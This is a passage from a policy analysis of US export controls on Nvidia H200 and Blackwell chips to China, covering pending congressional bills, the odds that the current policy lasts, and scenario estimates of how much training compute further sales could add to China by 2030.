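3. BIS then gives Congress 30 days' notice of each licence it plans to approve, or 60 days if it sends the notice between 10 July and 7 September.

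BIS could therefore issue its first new licence about 44 days after the strategy arrived. Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department could finish it quickly and reopen sales within two months, or delay it and keep sales closed indefinitely. The strategy must also assess whether China would cut its own chip production if it could buy American chips, a question on which Nvidia and its critics disagree.

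The end of existing licences could matter most for the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong. If Nvidia still owns them, it would probably need a new licence to hand them over to Chinese buyers.

### How much power Congress would gain

The House text lets Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30-day waiting period. But a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and a president whose own officials had proposed the licence would be unlikely to sign. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions Congress had passed against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The Senate text from April includes the waiting period but has no provision for a joint resolution.

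Congress would still learn more from the notices than it knows now. BIS would have to send it each application with the buyer's name, the number of chips and the licence conditions. A resolution could make the buyer and quantity public, whereas the list of applications that Congress received in 2026 was confidential.

The bill's certifications could restrict sales more than the resolutions would. Before approving a licence, BIS would have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and never will. That would be hard to certify for Alibaba or Tencent, since the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

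BIS would also have to certify that the licence will not harm the US lead over China in total installed processing power. Taken literally, this would rule out any H200 licence, because each chip sent to China narrows the lead slightly. But the text does not assign a court or outside agency to check the certifications. An administration that wanted to sell could argue that a small change does no harm, so the effect would depend on who runs BIS.

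### From a two-year ban to 18 months

The version in the Senate's defence bill appears milder. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) announced in July that this version would extend Trump's ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. The summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the bill writes the administration's H200 rule into law. The summary does not mention ending existing licences.

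| Version | Blackwell-class chips | Existing H200 licences | New H200 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Banned; BIS may change the limits two years after the strategy | End at once | None until the strategy, then 30 days' notice |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Same | End at once | Same, but Congress can pass a resolution to block them |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Banned for 18 months | Not in the summary | BIS must certify to Congress that US supply is safe |
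| Final package, as reported in December 2026 | Banned for at least 18 months | Not reported | Congress has 30 days to block them |

If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would expire in June 2028. His timetable for allowing Blackwell sales is "two or three years" from November 2026, which means November 2028 at the earliest, five months after the ban expired. The ban would therefore mostly forbid sales that he says he does not yet want to allow. Congress would have to renew it to bind him in his last months in office or to bind his successor.

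### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would leave H200 licences in place but require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. A Senate text published by the U.S. Congress gives the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement. Exporters would also have to report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

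Location checks would help BIS find an H200 that a licensed buyer had resold. They would not show who was using a chip remotely, which is the harder problem with licensed sales. They might also give Beijing a reason to keep H200s out. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about tracking in the H20 in 2025, when such features were only a proposal. The bill would make them compulsory. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI told congressional leaders in September that the bill would reinforce the view that American products "cannot be trusted".

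The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China. This would affect Huawei's production but not H200 licences.

### Progress by December 2026

Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Senate Republicans had agreed to include the chip measures, but the bill was stuck until after the November elections.

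On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include all three measures in the combined defense bill. They expected to release the bill within days, and both houses still had to pass it.

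The White House had not said clearly whether Trump would accept the measures. When Democrats called him weak on export controls in September, a spokesperson told Roll Call that his controls were the most rigorous in modern history, but did not endorse the bills. Trump could veto the whole defence bill, as he did in 2020, but Congress overrode that veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it are much harder to stop than separate bills.

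Measures attached to the annual defence bill do not always become law, however. In 2025 Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before exporting to China, passed the Senate as part of that year's defence bill. Administration officials then phoned senior House members, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and urged them to oppose it, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. Negotiators left it out of the bill, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called a major win for Nvidia.

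Two things have changed since then. The AI Overwatch Act would change the administration's policy less, because it bans chips that Trump already refuses to sell and keeps a route for the H200. Nvidia has also eased its opposition. The GAIN AI Act partly succeeded, as BIS put its main idea, protecting American supply, into the H200 rule a month later.

### Nvidia and the Senate inquiry

Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, the same month he resigned, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The witness list in the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* gives his title as president and chief executive on 3 December.

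At that hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. House investigators had questioned him for more than 11 hours two days before the hearing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that some senators wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

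Nvidia's position has shifted under this pressure. On 30 November it said that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Less than three months earlier, its trade group was lobbying against mandatory location tracking. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his earlier bill, and added, "now you're saying you're for it?"

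Nvidia has good reason to sound cooperative while it is under investigation, so the change may not last. Huang has argued for sales to China throughout, and his return makes a new attempt more likely than it looked in mid-November. But Nvidia can afford to give up its licensed sales to China, which were a tiny part of its revenue even at their peak. It would lose more if Congress restricted sales to other countries because of smuggling.

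### Tighter rules for overseas data centres

BIS left H200 licences in force when it issued the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, which shows that the administration can tighten controls without giving up the H200 policy. The two decisions are consistent if officials want Chinese companies to buy older chips under licence but not to rent Blackwells abroad. The defence package would write limits on remote access into law, so a later president could not simply withdraw them.

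### The case for expecting a reversal

No version of the US limits on chip sales to China since 2022 has lasted longer than 17 months, the time between the second rule and the H20 ban. To stay in place until the end of 2030, the H200 policy would have to last about 60 months, three and a half times as long.

Political support for stricter controls is also growing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has accused Trump of negotiating away export controls, and Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set the policy by law. Once Democrats chair the committees, they can demand BIS's licence records, call its officials to testify and add stricter terms to the next defence bill.

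Many Republicans agree with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits.

A scandal could reverse the policy faster than a law could. If investigators found licensed H200s in a Chinese military data centre, Trump would find the policy hard to defend, and BIS could stop issuing licences the same day. No such case is public, but the inquiries make discovery more likely.

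### The case for expecting the policy to last

Congress cannot end the policy against Trump's wishes without a two-thirds majority in each house, and Trump has shown little sign of giving it up. He called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

Relations with China also give the US a reason to keep the policy. Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 and went to Shenzhen in November. Withdrawing H200 licences could upset the talks, even though Beijing has let in few of the chips. China has used its rare earth metals as leverage before, and it has already objected to the bills in Congress, saying they would disrupt chip supply chains.

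The small number of deliveries makes the policy easier to keep, because critics can point to little visible harm. Most of them now seem more concerned about Blackwell. The bills in Congress would set the limit just above the H200, and Banks presents his bill as support for Trump's policy.

The case against selling the H200 to China also weakens as the chip falls further behind Nvidia's newest ones. A president who took office in 2029 could ban the sales quickly but would gain little.

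The reasons to expect the looser policy to last seem stronger until January 2029. There is roughly a 70 per cent chance that BIS will still be considering H200 licence applications then, allowing for a short interruption if the final bill cancels existing licences. The chance that the policy lasts until the end of 2030 falls to perhaps 55 per cent, because a new president may want to replace it.

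The looser policy is less likely to extend to Blackwell chips. There is perhaps a one in three chance that Nvidia can legally sell them to China by the end of 2030. The decision will probably fall to Trump's successor, who could argue, as Trump has, that Nvidia will have better chips by then.

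## How much training compute further sales could add by 2030

If Nvidia can sell China only H200s, and only up to the current US cap, further sales would raise the computing power in China at the end of 2030 by perhaps 3 to 7 per cent. Unlimited sales of chips two generations old could raise it by a third to four-fifths, but even that equals only two to four months of growth in the largest training runs at their current rate. The sales would matter far more if Chinese developers still can't train large models on Huawei's chips in 2030.

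### Published estimates

We found no published forecast of US chip sales to China for 2028, 2029 or 2030, so the four scenarios below are our own calculations.

The nearest published estimate is McGuire's. He considered a case with sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, and estimated that the 2027 sales would equal about 3 per cent of the computing power Nvidia would make that year. Each of the four companies he considered would have owned 1.9 million H200s by the end of 2027.

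Epoch AI's optimistic forecast is that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This assumes that Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 per cent of them for high-bandwidth memory. That would be 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory wafers as at the end of 2026. Even then, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

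Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training runs worldwide. In its median scenario, they grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. The largest cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, where investment levels off, and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI lowered its initial investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios because the training runs would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity.

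CSIS cites experts who think a single leading model could require millions of chips by 2030.

### The largest runs so far

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Newer American models have probably used more training compute. If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. A run of that size is feasible but demanding. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's tracking of large sites. The whole site would complete 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation.

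Chinese training runs are much smaller, at least those with enough published detail to estimate their compute. *Kimi K2* (2025), the developers' report on the Chinese model of that name, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text. At six operations per active weight per token, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Its successor, Kimi K3, was the largest model with downloadable weights when it came out in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 104 billion active weights for it. Training K3 would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP if it used as much text as K2, or about 2 × 10²⁵ if it used twice as much. The comparisons below use the higher figure, which is a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. ByteDance or Alibaba may have trained something larger without publishing the details.

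### The formula

The earlier formula for a training run needs one more term, because a country never puts all its new chips into one run:

added FLOP in one run = chips × speed × utilisation × duration × share of the chips used in that run

Suppose that China receives 890,000 H200s, CNAS's estimate of the current cap, and that one developer uses a quarter of them for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

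890,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.25 = 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 1.5 times Grok 4's run and 38 times the estimate for Kimi K3.

A multiple like this is easier to judge as a length of time. At fivefold growth a year:

months of growth = 12 × log(multiple) ÷ log(5)

On this trend, training compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows tenfold every 17 months. American developers would have reached a run 1.5 times the size of Grok 4's by October 2025, three months after Grok 4.

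### Four scenarios

The scenarios start after Nvidia's halt in November 2026. They leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and weaker products such as the RTX Pro cards.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H200s up to the cap | 500,000 H200s | 200,000 H200s | 100,000 H200s | 0 |
| Three-year lag | 500,000 H200s | 200,000 H200s | 500,000 B300s | 500,000 Rubins |
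| Two generations old, no limit | 1 million H200s | 1.5 million H200s | 1.1 million B300s | 1.25 million B300s |

**No further sales.** Either government could bring this about. Chinese companies would still want the chips, but would have to rely on Chinese ones.

In one scenario, Nvidia sells as many H200s as the US cap allows. It has probably sold about 90,000 of the 890,000 permitted, which leaves about 800,000. The stock reported in Hong Kong could cover the first year, and Nvidia would have to make some of the rest. This scenario assumes that the Chinese government lets in every chip the US allows, which it has not done so far.

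With a **three-year lag**, the first large deliveries of B300s would come in 2029 and of Rubins in 2030, because licensing would take some months after each chip became eligible. The 50 per cent cap would hardly limit sales, since American customers are buying millions of these chips. In this scenario Beijing sets the limit, admitting half a million chips a year to protect Huawei's sales. Half a million B300s would cost about $20 billion at Epoch AI's price of $40,000 each, which companies could afford.

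If the US allowed unlimited sales of chips at least two generations behind the newest, China could buy Hoppers until Feynman replaces Rubin as the newest generation in 2028, and Blackwells after that. It couldn't buy Rubins until Feynman's successor came out, perhaps in 2030. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 billion to $50 billion. This scenario treats that as a yearly budget from 2028 and assumes that Beijing lets companies spend it. Supply would limit sales in 2027, because Nvidia would have to make about half of the million H200s while short of memory for newer chips.

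### Ageing and electricity

Chips fail, and companies move older ones to less demanding work, so the scenarios assume that a tenth of the remaining chips leave training each year. An H200 delivered in 2027 therefore counts as 0.73 of a chip at the end of 2030.

This may overstate the H200's contribution. The Institute for Progress found that developers have typically trained leading models on a generation of chips for about four years. The H200 came out in 2024, so on that pattern developers would stop using it for leading models in 2028, and sales under the cap would add nothing to the training of those models in 2030. But the pattern comes from companies that could buy better chips. Huawei's first chip to beat the H200 is due only in late 2027, which gives Chinese developers a reason to keep using their H200s for longer.

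Electricity costs are unlikely to push H200s out of use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,275 watts of server power for each H200, or about 1,450 watts with networking and other equipment. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one chip all year costs about $890 before cooling. Renting it out for the year at this year's US price of $4 an hour would bring in about $35,000.

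The 100-day run in the example, on 222,500 H200s, would use about $54 million of electricity. The chips would cost $6 billion.

Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. That is 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, about 45 per cent more than an H200. Imports would therefore slightly reduce the electricity China needs for a given amount of computing.

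### What each scenario adds

Measured by 8-bit speed, a B300 counts as 2.3 H100s and a Rubin as 8.8. As before, the assumed training run uses a quarter of the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and each H100-equivalent has the 16-bit speed of an H100.

| Scenario | H100-equivalents delivered, 2027–2030 | Still in use at the end of 2030 | Added FLOP in one run | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
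| No further sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H200s up to the cap | 0.8 million | 0.6 million | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times |
| Three-year lag | 6.3 million | 6.0 million | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 10 times |
| Two generations old, no limit | 7.8 million | 7.0 million | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 times |

The three-year lag adds nearly as much compute as unlimited sales, with far fewer chips. Almost three-quarters of its total comes from the half a million Rubins that arrive in 2030. If China received B300s that year instead, the total in use would fall from 6.0 million to 2.7 million. With a two-year lag, it would rise to 9.7 million because Rubins would arrive in both 2029 and 2030. When a new chip generation becomes eligible can therefore matter more than how many chips are sold.

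How much difference the imports make depends on what China has without them. Two paths for Huawei's output cover a wide range:

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 7.8 million |
| Fast | 0.8 million | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million | 20.8 million |

Both paths use Epoch AI's forecast for 2028. After that, output doubles each year on the slow path and reaches the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030 on the fast path. The figures for 2027 and 2029 are assumptions. Other Chinese chipmakers would add output to both paths, though they compete with Huawei for memory.

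Deliveries under the cap would equal 10 per cent of Huawei's total output on the slow path and 4 per cent on the fast path. Unlimited sales would equal about 100 per cent on the slow path and about 38 per cent on the fast path.

China would have 8.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 on the slow path and 21.7 million on the fast path, counting the chips it already has and allowing for ageing. The next table shows how much larger a training run could be with imports if developers used the same share of all the chips in the country. The last column instead assumes that they can train large models only on foreign chips other than the H20, of which about 440,000 H100-equivalents would remain from today's stock.

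| Scenario | Slow path | Fast path | Foreign chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s up to the cap | 1.07 times (0.5 months) | 1.03 times (0.2 months) | 2.4 times (6.5 months) |
| Three-year lag | 1.7 times (3.8 months) | 1.3 times (1.8 months) | 15 times (20 months) |
| Two generations old, no limit | 1.8 times (4.4 months) | 1.3 times (2.1 months) | 17 times (21 months) |

The last column is an extreme case, because developers have already begun to train on Ascends. But it shows that the value of imports depends more on Huawei's software than on the sales figures. Even large imports are worth only a few months if Ascends become good training chips, but a modest number of H200s could more than double the largest training run if they don't.

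The first two columns are also upper limits in one respect, because by 2030 Huawei may make enough chips that imports would replace some of its sales.

Imports under the cap would matter more in the next two years than in 2030. At the end of 2028, before Chinese production has grown much, they would raise total compute in China by 17 per cent, equivalent to about 1.2 months.

None of these scenarios would bring China level with the United States. If American training runs grow from Grok 4 at Epoch AI's median rate, the largest would reach about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. A Chinese run using a quarter of all the AI compute in the country, with unlimited imports and the slow path for Huawei, would reach 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2030, about a thirty-fifth as much. If American investment levelled off at $30 billion per cluster, the largest American run would be about five times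 the size of the Chinese one.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table returns to the example of 890,000 H200s, which gave 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | High value | FLOP, low | FLOP, high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 2.3 million | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 46 |
| Share in one run | 2% | 50% | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 25 |
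| Duration | 50 days | 250 days | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| Utilisation | 15% | 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| Speed | 16-bit | 8-bit | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 |

The estimate depends most on the number of chips. The low value is roughly the number that reached the mainland under licence by November 2026, and the high value is CNAS's estimate of the number if officials licensed every newly eligible chip.

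The share of the chips used in a single training run gets much less attention in the debate over exports. A share of 2 per cent is realistic. It would result if ten companies each bought a tenth of the chips and each used a fifth of its purchase for its largest run.

Utilisation could well be lower than 40 per cent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, and much less for reinforcement learning. They chose low values because they took the H800, which has slower links, as the typical chip, so the upper half of their range seems more suitable for the H200.

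Developers can increase training compute without extra chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It thinks training runs may stop getting longer around 2027, because a developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated methods and hardware.

The figures in months also depend on how fast the computing power used in the largest training runs grows. Fivefold growth a year may not last until 2030, because the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers have made up the difference partly by lengthening runs and taking a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. If growth in the largest runs slowed to 2.5-fold a year, every figure in months would rise by about three-quarters,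 and unlimited sales would be worth nearly eight months on the slow path instead of 4.4.

### Why more chips need not mean a larger run

China could already train a model with much more compute than Kimi K3 used. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, near Beijing, has had the computing power of about 130,000 H100s since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In theory, the whole site could complete 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training run. So the number of chips in the country can't be the only limit on the size of Chinese training runs.

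One reason is that many companies share the chips. If the roughly ten licensed buyers divided 890,000 H200s equally and each used half of its chips for one run, the largest run would gain 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the amount in the example.

American computing power is also spread across many companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half. Even so, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost twice what the cap would allow for all of China.

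Each company also has other uses for its chips, most obviously inference. IAPS calculated that 100,000 H200s could let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. A company with that many users might earn more by using its chips to answer their questions than by training a larger model.

Research takes up much of the rest. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The remainder paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

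A company that follows others can in theory skip some of these experiments, which would let Chinese developers put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's figure fits this but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

Extra chips let a developer test more ideas before it commits to a large run, so a country can gain from imports even if its largest run stays the same size. A forecast of the largest single run leaves out this benefit. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the number of GPT-4-scale runs that the largest American site could do each month to grow from more than 20 in December 2025 to more than 225 by the end of 2027.

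Developers may also decide that a larger run is not worth the money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed people in 2025. At the earlier rate of growth, its successor, GPT-5, would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training. OpenAI used less, although it had more chips than ever.

The Chinese government could concentrate chips in one company. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only one developer with enough computing power to keep up. It expects Beijing to build clusters of 100,000 chips or more to make that possible. If one company used all 890,000 H200s for a single 100-day training run, it would complete 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

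But the advantage would shrink quickly. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. By the summer, Colossus 2 had grown to about four times that size. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, more than four times the entire cap.

Beijing has so far divided the H200s among companies instead. One company's batch of 10,000 could complete 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is probably more than Kimi K3's training required, but only about a fifteenth of what Grok 4's required.
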